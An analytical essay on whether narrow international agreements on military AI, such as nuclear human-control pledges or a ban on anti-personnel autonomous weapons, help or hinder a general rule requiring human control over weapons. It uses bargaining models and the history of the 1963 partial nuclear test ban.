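# Narrow military AI agreements: do they lead to general human control rules or take their place?

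## Narrow agreements, general human control rules, and how one could affect the other

Armed forces are handing parts of the use of force to software, and governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of it people must control. A *general human control rule* would require human control over the use of force by any weapon that selects and engages targets. A *narrow agreement* covers only one use or one class of target. Examples include promises that people will make any decision to use nuclear weapons and a ban, often proposed but not yet adopted, on autonomous weapons that target people. A narrow agreement may be a binding treaty or an unenforceable political commitment.

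Governments make narrow promises more readily than general ones, and supporters of a general rule disagree about whether this helps. Some think a narrow agreement gets states used to accepting a limit and gives them wording and habits they can extend later. Others think governments take credit for having dealt with the problem and then stop. Both views could be wrong, since a narrow agreement may change nothing beyond what it covers.

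UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. In November, however, states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In 2024, the presidents of the United States and China had already affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Governments that want a general rule therefore have until 2028 to decide whether to hold out for all of it or accept part of it first and hope to get the rest later.

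### Autonomous weapons and AI that advises

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Anews explains that the person who activates it decides beforehand what kind of target it may attack, but may not know which one it will hit, or when or where. One example is a munition that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar, then dives on the radar. Even an advanced drone is not autonomous in this sense if a pilot watches its video feed and fires the missile.

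*Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (Creutz, 2026) sets out a common shorthand for the human's role. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack until someone approves. With a human *on* the loop, someone watches and can step in. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. A weapon with a human on the loop still selects and attacks targets by itself unless somebody stops it, so most of the hard arguments about control concern how realistic the chance to stop it is.

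Even a "general" human control rule for autonomous weapons would probably not cover AI that only advises. Software that sifts surveillance data and recommends targets to an officer, who then decides, is not an autonomous weapon, although the difference becomes small if the officer approves each recommendation in a few seconds. For this reason, debates on autonomous weapons often mention Lavender, the AI-assisted system that Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members. Creutz notes that states and manufacturers seem unwilling to say whether such cases involved fully autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly discusses advisory and other military AI in a separate series of resolutions.

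Autonomy also does not depend on AI, since a weapon can follow fixed instructions without machine learning. Creutz gives the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack.

How far a general rule would reach depends on how it defines autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed these weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted a definition by consensus. It covers weapons and components operating together that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without intervention by the human operating the system. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on the word "lethal". Most other states wanted to remove it,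 partly because they feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects.

In other respects the definition may be very wide. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", a phrase dropped from the final text. A sensor far from the launcher might now count as part of the weapon merely because it could feed data into an attack.

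### What a general human control rule would require

Most people call the general standard *meaningful human control*. States disagree about both the wording and how much control it should require. Argentina and thirteen co-sponsors based a draft treaty on the idea in 2023. Bruun and colleagues take the phrase to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a human. Eleven European states argued in 2025 that the human involvement the law requires depends on the circumstances. The GGE's Dutch chair proposed "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as a compromise. Most states accepted it, though some, including India and Israel, had reservations.

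The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's evolving draft, lists measures for human control of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The December 2025 version calls for states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon may make by itself. It also calls for safeguards so that the system does not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, someone can deactivate it in time or it disables itself, and it operates under a responsible chain of command. In an invented example, a commander who sends out munitions to hunt tanks might confine them to one valley, for two hours, with no more than four strikes, and keep the means to call them off. She would not approve each strike, so someone who thinks control requires that will find the measures weak, while someone who thinks judgement at the moment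 of launch is enough will find them burdensome.

The measures are also worded softly, as things states "should" do. The elements that the GGE adopted in September 2026 are not binding either, and Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. At the same preparatory meeting, according to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but argued that its "specific forms and methods" should be up to states. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

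States disagree about whether existing law already requires human control. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, obliges armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that this law implicitly requires human control. The United States regards control and judgement as useful guidance for obeying the law, but denies that the law already requires them. Nearly every government can therefore endorse "human control" in a speech, but a general rule would exist only once states had agreed on a duty that a government could breach.

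### The two narrow candidates

The proposed nuclear agreement would cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2025 report on military AI, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any such decision. The agreement would bind few governments and would not cover conventional weapons. On its face, it would also permit AI in early warning or planning, as long as a person makes the final decision.

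The other candidate is a ban on *anti-personnel* autonomous weapons, which are directed at people. *Anti-materiel* ones, which are directed at objects such as vehicles, radars or buildings, would still be allowed. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) offers treaty wording under which the ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", along with weapons whose target profile (the set of features that the sensors look for) otherwise represents people. On an ordinary reading, a weapon that searches for the shape and heat of a tank would stay legal because its profile represents a vehicle, even though its use kills crew members.

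The ICRC gives several reasons for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects them to spread to policing, where the law permits lethal force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. The draft elements that states took into the GGE's final session did not include this ban.

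The ICRC proposes this ban as part of a wider treaty, not as a stand-alone agreement. That treaty would also set requirements for human control and allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships or missiles. If states adopted the same wording as a separate agreement, they would ban one class of weapon but leave the control of all others unchanged.

### The two-tier approach

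Most governments that want new rules support a two-tiered approach. Bruun's *Towards a Two-tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes this as banning certain types and uses of autonomous weapons and placing limits and requirements on the rest. Creutz lists Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands as leading supporters. African, Latin American and Caribbean states have mostly asked for a complete ban. The United States, Israel and Russia see no need for new binding rules. China accepts the two tiers in principle but wants states to agree on definitions first.

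A two-tier instrument is not narrow, because its second tier regulates every autonomous weapon that the first does not prohibit. How much it would change depends on what states put in each tier. The version with the widest support prohibits weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, which are already unlawful to use. The ICRC proposed its additions partly so that the text would do more than restate existing law. The instrument could also become a narrow agreement if states adopt the prohibitions and postpone the regulations.

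### Where states negotiate

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto and notes that the most recent protocol dates from 2003. Supporters of the consensus rule reply that the states that build the weapons have agreed to any text that passes. Russia wants all discussion to stay in the CCW, and Creutz thinks great powers favour the forum because they can stall the majority there.

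The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a majority could use it to launch treaty talks even if other states object, though the treaty would bind only the states that join it. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called for negotiations on an instrument by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against. Such resolutions do not bind states. The Assembly's debates also cover policing and human rights, which the CCW, a treaty about armed conflict, mostly leaves out. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008.

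Governments can also make less formal commitments. Two governments can issue a joint statement quickly, with no text for others to sign and no means of checking compliance. Governments can also hold voluntary summits, such as the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. The United States launched a Political Declaration on the military use of AI in 2023. Guterres's 2025 report records the view that such initiatives, though useful, could undermine more inclusive efforts at the UN.

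The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so its agreements tend to go only as far as the most reluctant member will accept. A narrow CCW text may therefore not have displaced a general rule, because members may never have been able to agree on one there.

### Stepping stone, ceiling or no effect

A narrow agreement is a *stepping stone* if it makes the general rule more likely or earlier than it would have been without the agreement. It is a *ceiling* if it makes the general rule less likely or later. It may also have no effect, either because it has few consequences or because its helpful and harmful effects roughly cancel out.

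All three claims compare how likely states are to adopt a general rule by, say, 2040 if they first conclude a narrow agreement and if they do not. The agreement is a stepping stone if it makes a general rule more likely and a ceiling if it makes one less likely. Researchers can observe what happens with the agreement or without it, but not both, and the order in which treaties are adopted can be a very misleading guide to whether one led to another.

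Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a general rule is 50 per cent without a narrow agreement (*q*) and 30 per cent with one (*p*). The narrow agreement is then a ceiling, but in three cases out of ten the general rule arrives anyway, and observers will cite the sequence as proof that small steps work. Now suppose that *q* is 2 per cent and *p* is 10 per cent. The narrow agreement has made the general rule five times as likely, yet nine times out of ten no general rule appears, and critics will blame the narrow agreement. Whether a broader treaty follows therefore does not prove whether the narrow agreement was a stepping stone or a ceiling.

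Common causes make this worse. When relations between rivals improve, they may sign a narrow agreement and later a broad one, even if the first did not help bring about the second. The bias can also run the other way, since governments often pursue narrow agreements because they cannot get broad ones.

The effect of a narrow agreement depends largely on what would have happened without it. If the United States and Russia would have blocked a general rule in every forum they sit in, little is lost by agreeing only to a ban on targeting people. But if a large majority of states was about to leave the CCW and write a treaty without them, a modest agreement that keeps everyone negotiating there could prevent that treaty. People who disagree about narrow agreements are often disagreeing about which of these outcomes was more likely, I suspect without realizing it.

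A narrow agreement can also cause *displacement*, the movement of restricted activity into areas the agreement leaves open. For instance, engineers barred from building weapons that target people may turn to weapons that target vehicles. Armies and firms that have invested in those areas then have a reason to resist a wider rule, which is one way a ceiling could form.

### Four signs to look for

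Nobody can observe what would have happened without a narrow agreement, but treaty texts, meeting records and press coverage offer some evidence of its effect on general rules. Four signs are worth checking for any such agreement.

1. Does the text have a *follow-on clause*, which commits the parties to keep negotiating towards a wider agreement? A clause that names a forum and a date counts for more than a general promise to continue. Even so, promising to talk is cheap, and states may add the clause to console those who wanted more.

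2. Does its language reappear in broader texts? In 2019 the GGE agreed a set of guiding principles, one of which was that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". The same words stand in the chair's draft of December 2025. Those principles were not a narrow agreement, but they show how easy the tracing is. They also show its weakness, because a phrase may survive for six years precisely because it costs nobody anything.

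3. Do its parties cite it to refuse more? This is the most direct sign of a ceiling, provided that a government actually argues that the existing agreement is enough. Creutz reads the American declaration of 2023 as a signal of reluctance to accept binding rules, which is weaker evidence, since the reluctance may have come first. When Russia rejected new restrictions in September 2026 it relied on existing humanitarian law, an argument it would have had without any narrow agreement.

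4. Do negotiating time and public pressure fall after it? Meeting days are easy to count: the GGE had thirty between 2024 and 2026. Press coverage and campaign activity are harder to measure. Attention can also drift for other reasons. Bruun and colleagues found states cautious in other forums while the GGE's mandate ran. The General Assembly ordered two days of consultations in its 2024 resolution and merely encouraged further exchanges in 2025, although no agreement had yet been reached. A drop after a narrow agreement therefore means little until one knows whether attention was already falling before it.

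## What bargaining theory says about settling the easy part first

A narrow agreement can help or hurt a general rule only by changing what some government does later. A reluctant government might come to object less to the rule, or the rule's supporters might lose the means to press for it. Bargaining theory, which studies how parties reach or fail to reach a deal, helps show when each would happen, but is much less useful for estimating how often. Most of the formal work is about trade and climate policy, so applying it to weapons takes some care.

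### How a first agreement could make a second one easier

Parties to an arms treaty want to know whether the others are keeping it, but states have no agreed way to inspect a weapon for human control. From outside, a drone looks much the same whether or not a person approves each shot. To enforce a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, states might have to work out how to examine a target profile, what logs a weapon should keep, and how much of this a foreign inspector could see without learning military secrets. A general rule on human control would need similar methods, and states that had tried them on one class of weapon would know roughly how burdensome they are.

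The same practice could build trust, since each year in which a rival could have cheated and apparently did not is some evidence that it won't cheat the next year. For climate policy, *A new strategy for global climate protection* (2013) recommends "building block" regimes that largely enforce themselves and are linked to the UN climate system through shared monitoring and reporting of greenhouse gases. It argues that the resulting trust would help secure a comprehensive treaty. The monitoring seems to matter a lot. The American and Chinese presidents attached none when they affirmed human control over nuclear weapons use in 2024, so neither government can learn much about the other from an apparent lack of violations.

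States also need shared definitions. Negotiators deciding when a target profile "represents people" would face awkward cases, such as a sensor that detects motorcycles and so, in practice, their riders. Their answers would carry over to a wider treaty. This could save a lot of time, since the GGE took from 2017 to 2026 to adopt a definition of the weapons it was discussing.

A ban would also create work inside governments. An office in the defence ministry would have to review new weapons for compliance, and it would gain a budget, expertise and eventually a reason to favour extending the rule. This would only happen if the agreement gave officials something to do, and a sentence in a joint statement may not.

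Finally, governments may find that a restriction harms them less than they feared. The political scientist David Victor, quoted by Climate Central, expects much of the opposition to serious climate policy to fade as people learn what deep emissions cuts really cost and see that they are feasible. An army that stopped using autonomous weapons against people might likewise find that it lost few engagements as a result. But it might lose many, and experience weakens opposition only if the original fear was exaggerated.

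In an essay on the Paris climate agreement, Sabel and Victor call breaking up the grand problem into smaller units "a crucial first step". Small groups of countries can work on focused problems, and diplomats can in time combine the results into larger bargains. Supporters of a general human control rule care mostly about those larger bargains, which Sabel and Victor present as the best outcome Paris could lead to. Partial measures also work better in climate policy, because a tonne of carbon dioxide that one country avoids is useful even if no larger bargain follows, but a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon could lose much of its benefit if militaries switched to other kinds.

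### How it could get in the way

The most familiar worry is that supporters of a general rule lose leverage by signing the narrow agreement first. If a powerful state wants the narrow agreement, they can refuse to sign it unless the state also accepts the general rule. Once they have signed, they have nothing left to offer that the state wants.

Negotiators' time is also limited. Many foreign ministries send the same few diplomats to every disarmament meeting, so discussing which sensors detect people leaves them less time to discuss how much control a commander needs. However, governments can add meeting days when they care about a subject, so a shortage of time may reflect a lack of interest.

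The effect on public pressure worries campaigners more, I'd guess, than the effect on diplomats' diaries.

The uses of military AI that alarm people are machines that hunt humans and computers that launch nuclear missiles, and the two proposed narrow agreements would cover only those. A campaign that had won both would then have to interest the public in less alarming weapons, such as munitions that attack radars. The usual example of a narrow agreement easing public concern in this way is the partial test ban of 1963, which left underground explosions legal.

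A narrow agreement can also lock in a low standard. Suppose a treaty counted a weapon as under human control if a person had activated it within the past two days. Governments could later quote that wording whenever anyone asked for more. Shared definitions therefore help a general rule only if they are good. The nuclear promise has this weakness because it requires a human decision without specifying how much time or information the human must have. If negotiators copied that standard into a rule for conventional weapons, an officer who approved a list of targets in a few seconds would satisfy it.

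### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these mechanisms fit together. A reluctant power gains 3 from a narrow deal, perhaps because the deal restrains its rivals. It loses *c* from the general rule, after counting its gains from the rule binding others. Assume for now that the power signs anything that leaves it better off than not signing.

If supporters offer the two together, the power ends up with 3 − *c*, so it signs if *c* is below 3. If they offer the two separately, the power takes the narrow deal, keeps its 3 and then considers the general rule by itself. It refuses the general rule whenever *c* is above 0, because signing would leave it worse off. Splitting therefore loses supporters the general rule only when *c* is between 0 and 3. When *c* is below 0, the power would sign the general rule either way. When *c* is above 3, it would reject the package too.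 At *c* = 5, for example, the package would leave it 2 worse off.

If the narrow deal reduces the power's loss from the general rule by *d*, through any of the helpful mechanisms above, the remaining loss is *c* − *d*. The general rule follows when *c* is less than *d*.

| *c* | *d* | Both sold together | Narrow deal first | Effect of going narrow first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Passes: the power gains 1 | General rule fails: a loss of 1 remains | Ceiling |
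| 2 | 6 | Passes: the power gains 1 | General rule follows: the loss has become a gain of 4 | Same rule, but later |
| 5 | 1 | Fails: the power would lose 2 | General rule fails: a loss of 4 remains | None |
| 5 | 6 | Fails: the power would lose 2 | General rule follows: the loss has become a gain of 1 | Stepping stone |

With *c* = 2 and *d* = 6, the narrow deal is technically a ceiling because the general rule comes later than it had to, but few supporters would mind the delay much.

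The package passes when *c* is below 3, and the sequence works when *c* is below *d*. So supporters who don't know *c* can still compare the two strategies. Going narrow first gives the better chance if *d* is more than 3, meaning that the narrow deal reduces the power's opposition by more than the deal was worth to it as part of the package. If *c* were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, the package would pass 30 per cent of the time. The sequence would work 10 per cent of the time with *d* = 1 and 60 per cent with *d* = 6.

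The example leaves out at least three things that could change the answer.

The loss *c* can fall by itself. If it is 5 today, a new government might put it at 2. Supporters who had held back the narrow deal could then offer the package and get the general rule. If they had already concluded the narrow deal, and *d* was 1, the new government would face a remaining loss of 1 and refuse the general rule. So the claim that the package "was never available" applies only to the present. But while supporters wait, armies can go on using the weapons that the narrow deal would have banned.

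The value of *d* can also be negative. A government with *c* = −1 mildly favours the general rule and would sign it. Suppose a ban on weapons that target people causes displacement, and the country's arms firms lobby to protect their new business. If that moves *c* from −1 to 1, supporters have lost the general rule because of the narrow deal, even though *c* did not start between 0 and 3.

Finally, the result depends on how the narrow deal affects the power. So far *d* has been a real reduction in what the power loses under the general rule. But a narrow deal might instead make refusal embarrassing, as when critics ask why people must control one weapon and not another. Suppose *c* = 5 and the embarrassment of refusing is 6. Once the power has signed the narrow deal, it would rather accept the general rule and lose 5 than refuse and lose 6. Overall it then has 3 − 5 = −2, so if it foresees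 this, it will not sign the narrow deal. Embarrassment can therefore make a state accept a general rule under which it loses more than 3 only if the state failed to foresee the embarrassment. Foreign ministries employ people to anticipate such pressure, and Türkiye's statement in September 2026 that the GGE's references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard looks like a precaution against it.

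### Issue linkage

Negotiating two agreements as a package is a form of *issue linkage*, which means making a deal on one question depend on a deal on another. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-publicized proposals for linkage came from states that dominated one area and wanted to use that power in others. They drew on the economic theory of exchange to describe a more cooperative reason for linkage. States that care about different issues can trade concessions and so reach more mutually beneficial agreements than they would by negotiating each issue separately.

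A standard bargaining model shows how large the effect is and why the order matters. Two states take turns making offers, and each loses a little of whatever it is waiting for when agreement is delayed. State A values all of issue X at 4 and all of issue Y at 1. State B values X at 1 and Y at 4.

- If they bargain over each issue separately but at the same time, they split both down the middle, and each gets 2.5.
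- If every offer must cover both issues, A takes all of X and B takes all of Y, and each gets 4.
- If they settle X first, put it into effect, and only then turn to Y, A gets all of X and half of Y, worth 4.5. B gets only half of Y, worth 2.

B does worse in the last case than if the two issues had been unconnected. While the states negotiate over X, B is in a hurry because it cares more about Y, and talks on Y cannot start until X is settled. Once A has X, it loses little by holding out for half of Y. The state whose favourite issue comes first gains from the order, so the other state should insist on negotiating both together.

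If a reluctant power wants the narrow agreement and its opponents want the general rule, settling the narrow agreement first puts those opponents in B's position. However, the model fits arms control only roughly. It has two parties that each know exactly what the other values, and the first agreement is final. Far more than two states negotiate in the CCW, and a government can withdraw from a joint statement at any time. In the model, delay also hurts both sides. A state with a lead in autonomous weapons may gain from delay on a general rule, which would leave its opponents in a weaker position than B's.

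Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, describe linkage as a framework in which countries "force themselves" to negotiate on two issues jointly. They credit the idea to Tollison and Willett and to a 1983 paper by Sebenius. They note that these writers had security in mind as well as the environment and emphasized the added transaction costs, the time and effort needed to reach a deal. Those costs could be severe under the CCW's consensus rule, since each added issue gives some government another reason to object.

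There is also a domestic argument for packages. The economist David Flath argues in *World Economics* that countries need trade treaties, even if free trade is already their best policy, because wide-ranging talks turn a question about protecting one industry into a question about protecting many, which makes it harder for one industry's lobby to win. It is doubtful that this carries over to weapons. A broad trade deal brings in exporters who will argue for it because they stand to gain. A general human control rule might instead unite the army, navy and air force against it, while only the units that wanted the banned weapon would object to a narrow ban.

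### Whether supporters have anything to withhold

The bargaining-chip argument assumes that supporters of the general rule can block the narrow deal. That looks false for the nuclear promise, since the United States and China did not need anyone else's consent to affirm human control over nuclear weapons use, and the other nuclear-armed states would not need it either. Non-nuclear states could withhold praise, which may be worth something. They could also point to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which they gave up nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers undertook to pursue disarmament. But a threat to leave that treaty over human control of anti-tank drones would not be credible.

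The nuclear powers have bargaining leverage over each other, but none of them seems likely to use it to get a general rule. The United States and Russia voted against negotiations in October 2026, and China wants to settle definitions first.

If nobody can offer the package, the general rule passes only when *c* is below 0 without the narrow deal, and when *c* is below *d* with it. The narrow deal now helps if *d* is positive, rather than only if *d* is above 3, and hurts if *d* is negative. Critics who object that non-nuclear states "gave away" the nuclear promise are therefore mistaken, because it was never theirs to give. They may still be right that the promise relieved public pressure or set a low standard.

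Supporters of a general rule more plausibly have a bargaining chip when the narrow agreement is a ban on weapons that target people. Within the CCW, any party could block a ban that did not come with the general rule. Outside the CCW, supporters could decline to write the ban as a separate treaty. Two doubts remain about this leverage.

The reluctant power may not want anything that supporters control. If it values the ban because the ban would restrain its rivals, it needs its rivals' signatures, and a refusal to sign by a supporter such as Austria would do it little harm. If it does not want the ban at all, supporters gain no leverage by withholding their signatures.

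The other doubt is whether supporters of the general rule would hold out for it, since they want the ban as well. Suppose they value the ban at 4 and the general rule at a further 10, and expect to get nothing if they demand both and fail. Holding out is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 4 in 14, or about 29 per cent, which is not an unreasonable threshold. But the reluctant power knows that supporters will be tempted to settle for the ban alone if talks stall, so it has a reason to stall. To make their threat believable, supporters would need a commitment that is damaging to break, such as a public pledge by a large group of states not to join a stand-alone ban, but they would find that pledge hard to explain to people living under threat from drones.

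### Three models of starting small

Several political scientists have asked why states often begin with modest cooperation and expand it later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that many multilateral organizations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include, and argue that this can be a rational choice.

Starting with fewer states could produce a stricter rule. Suppose five states want rules of strictness 10, 9, 8, 3 and 1, respectively. If all five draft the rule and any of them can block a text stricter than it wants, they end up at 1. If the three states that want the strictest rules draft it first, they can settle on 8, and the other two must then decide whether to join on those terms. If they join, they cannot weaken the rule without the founders' consent.

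An agreement of this kind is narrow in membership, whereas a ban on targeting people is narrow in subject. The argument therefore supports a general rule among willing states more than a partial rule among all states. It also depends on the remaining states having a reason to join. A trading bloc can keep its market closed to outsiders, but a state that stays out of a weapons treaty still benefits from its members' restraint. The states with the most advanced weapons might never join.

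Urpelainen (2011), in *Domestic reform as a rationale for gradualism in international cooperation*, gives a reason for states to deepen cooperation gradually. In his game-theoretic model, states can carry out domestic reforms that make later cooperation less burdensome, which is close to what *d* stands for in the worked example. The reforms are themselves burdensome, and states have to enforce them on one another. A state that has reformed is less able to punish a cheat by suspending cooperation, so defection after reform does particular damage. In the model, states therefore reform gradually. They reform further and faster when they have more collective power to enforce the deal, or when there are fewer of them.

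That last result favours an agreement among the handful of nuclear-armed states over one among the CCW's 128 parties, at least on speed. The warning about punishment also applies, though imperfectly. An army that has rewritten its procedures and retrained its crews to keep people in control cannot quickly go back, so its threat to do so if a rival cheats is weak. But the model depends on reform that makes the later rule easier to comply with. A government that promises only what it was already doing has reformed nothing, so its *d* from this source is zero.

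The most optimistic version is Urpelainen's *A model of dynamic climate governance: dream big, win small* (2013). He assumes that global warming is so complex that present politics do not allow an immediate solution. He argues that states should therefore pursue a series of feasible "small wins" that build the technological and political potential for more ambitious cooperation, guided by the "big dream" of a comprehensive regime. He applies the model to technology agreements and to climate finance between rich and poor countries.

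In the worked example, his premise means that *c* is above 3. This excludes by assumption the case in which splitting does harm, so the model cannot be used to show that small wins are safe when a comprehensive deal is within reach. After the lopsided UN vote for negotiations in October 2026, some supporters of a general rule may think such a deal is within reach, at least among willing states.

The comparison is also weak on technology. Cheaper solar panels make it easier for every country to accept a strict climate treaty, but better autonomous weapons make it harder to accept a strict human control rule, because a state gives up more by keeping people in the process. So *c* may be rising during the years it takes to achieve a sequence of small wins. Better tools for inspecting weapons would push *c* down, if anyone builds them.

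### Why the numbers stay unknown

Whether a narrow agreement is worth having first depends on the sizes of *c* and *d*, which further modelling cannot supply. Asking governments does not help much with *c*. A power with *c* = 2 gets 3 if its opponents split the package and only 1 if they hold it together, so it has good reason to say it would lose 5 under the general rule, as a power with *c* = 5 would.

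*d* has a similar problem. Diplomats who have spent years on a narrow agreement have reason to believe it will change minds, while campaigners who want the full rule have reason to doubt it. Researchers can at least check *d* against what states did after earlier agreements, for example by testing whether governments that accepted a partial rule later moved towards the full one faster than similar governments that had not. But even a clear answer would be an average across other weapons and decades, and *d* for a state such as Russia could be very different.

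## Nuclear testing: the partial ban of 1963 and the long wait for a full one

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a treaty to end all nuclear tests. In 1963 they signed one that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them underground. States did not agree on the text of a full ban until 1996, and thirty years later it is still not in force. Supporters of small steps can point out that a full treaty did follow the partial one, though sceptics can reply that it took 33 years.

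The American government has declassified many of its records of the talks, so historians can see what effects officials expected from a partial ban before there was one. Soviet motives are harder to establish, because these records mostly contain what Soviet diplomats told the Americans and how the Americans interpreted it.

### From a full ban to a "first phase"

Fear of fallout, the radioactive debris from an explosion, was a major reason governments began to negotiate. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describe the American "Bravo" test of 1954. It was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on the United States to respond.

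That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT). The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the others did the same. Talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October 1958, after all three governments had carried out some last tests.

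Within weeks, data from an American underground test series suggested that instruments would confuse far more earthquakes with explosions than the Geneva scientists had thought. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from talks between Eisenhower and the British prime minister Harold Macmillan in March 1959, Eisenhower's science adviser put the number that needed checking at about 1,500 a year, instead of 20 to 100. The new estimate, which formed part of the case for settling for less than a full ban, was wrong. Burr and Montford explain that the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that its work was so secret that nobody established the error for several years.

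At the March talks, Macmillan asked whether a ban on atmospheric tests alone would be enough. Eisenhower replied that it would address the health hazard but not the "fourth country problem", the spread of nuclear weapons beyond the three powers that then had them. Macmillan had suggested that even an atmospheric ban might deter newcomers. But he also warned that permitting any tests could leave a loophole for would-be nuclear powers, according to a memorandum of 23 March by John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, which Burr and Montford reproduce.

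The loophole became policy anyway. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* of 13 April, Eisenhower (1959) proposed phasing in the ban. Atmospheric tests would stop at once, since monitoring them did not require inspectors to visit Soviet territory, and negotiators would extend the agreement "as quickly as possible to cover all nuclear weapons tests". Khrushchev refused and insisted on a full ban. Eisenhower (1959) repeated the offer in May in a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev*, again without success.

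This was explicitly a stepping-stone proposal, but its American supporters wanted different things from it. Eisenhower wrote that he wanted all tests to end. McCone had been pressing since January for an atmospheric ban because it would let underground tests continue while the verification problem remained unsolved. The previous September, the physicist Edward Teller, who directed a weapons laboratory, had asked for underground tests to remain possible. Acting Secretary of State Christian Herter expected a propaganda victory if Moscow refused. No one could tell from the wording of the offer which of these people would be deciding policy once the first phase was in force.

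To close the loophole, Macmillan suggested pairing the atmospheric ban with a temporary halt to underground tests while talks on the rest continued, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. The department's *Memorandum of Discussion* records that he proposed a "gentlemen's agreement" of one year and then of two. The official who wrote that note argued against it.

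The three governments came close to something similar in the spring of 1960. The United States had offered to ban all tests except underground ones below about 20 kilotons. Moscow accepted on condition that all three also suspended the smaller tests during a joint research programme, and Eisenhower agreed to a one-year suspension. The governments left the number of inspections and the length of the suspension to be settled at a Paris summit in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The unfinished deal was probably closer to a full ban than anything on offer in 1963.

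### The argument over inspections

From then on, the dispute was largely about how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. In June 1959 American officials had talked of 100 inspections a year. Burr and Montford's documents show that the figures later fell.

| Date | What the United States and Britain asked for | What the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
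| July 1960 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| Spring 1961 | As few as 12 | No counter-offer that the Americans thought constructive |
| November 1961 | Inspections of some kind | None, with each country relying on its own instruments |
| January 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to accept 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | The principle of inspection, with no number | None |

Khrushchev believed that inspection was a cover for spying. He was partly right, since Eisenhower had hoped that it would open Soviet society to "qualified observers". Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. The number of inspections also caused confusion. Khrushchev said that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it, and his interpreter supported him. Khrushchev offered two or three as a concession to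 the American position, but was then told that the Americans wanted at least eight.

### Whether a full ban was available in 1963

By early 1963, Moscow would accept three inspections a year, and Kennedy had authorized his negotiator to settle for five. If that difference was the only obstacle to a full ban, agreeing to a partial one looks timid.

Some evidence supports this. By mid-1962, new American research had shown that the Soviet Union had fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for nuclear tests than officials had feared. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought a full ban would probably favour the United States, which was ahead in weapons design. The two sides had begun marking maps with sites for automatic seismographs. James Goodby, an American official who helped draft the treaty, recalled in an interview with ADST, an oral-history association for American diplomats, that negotiators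 hoped the Senate might accept five inspections if the Soviets allowed inspectors enough freedom.

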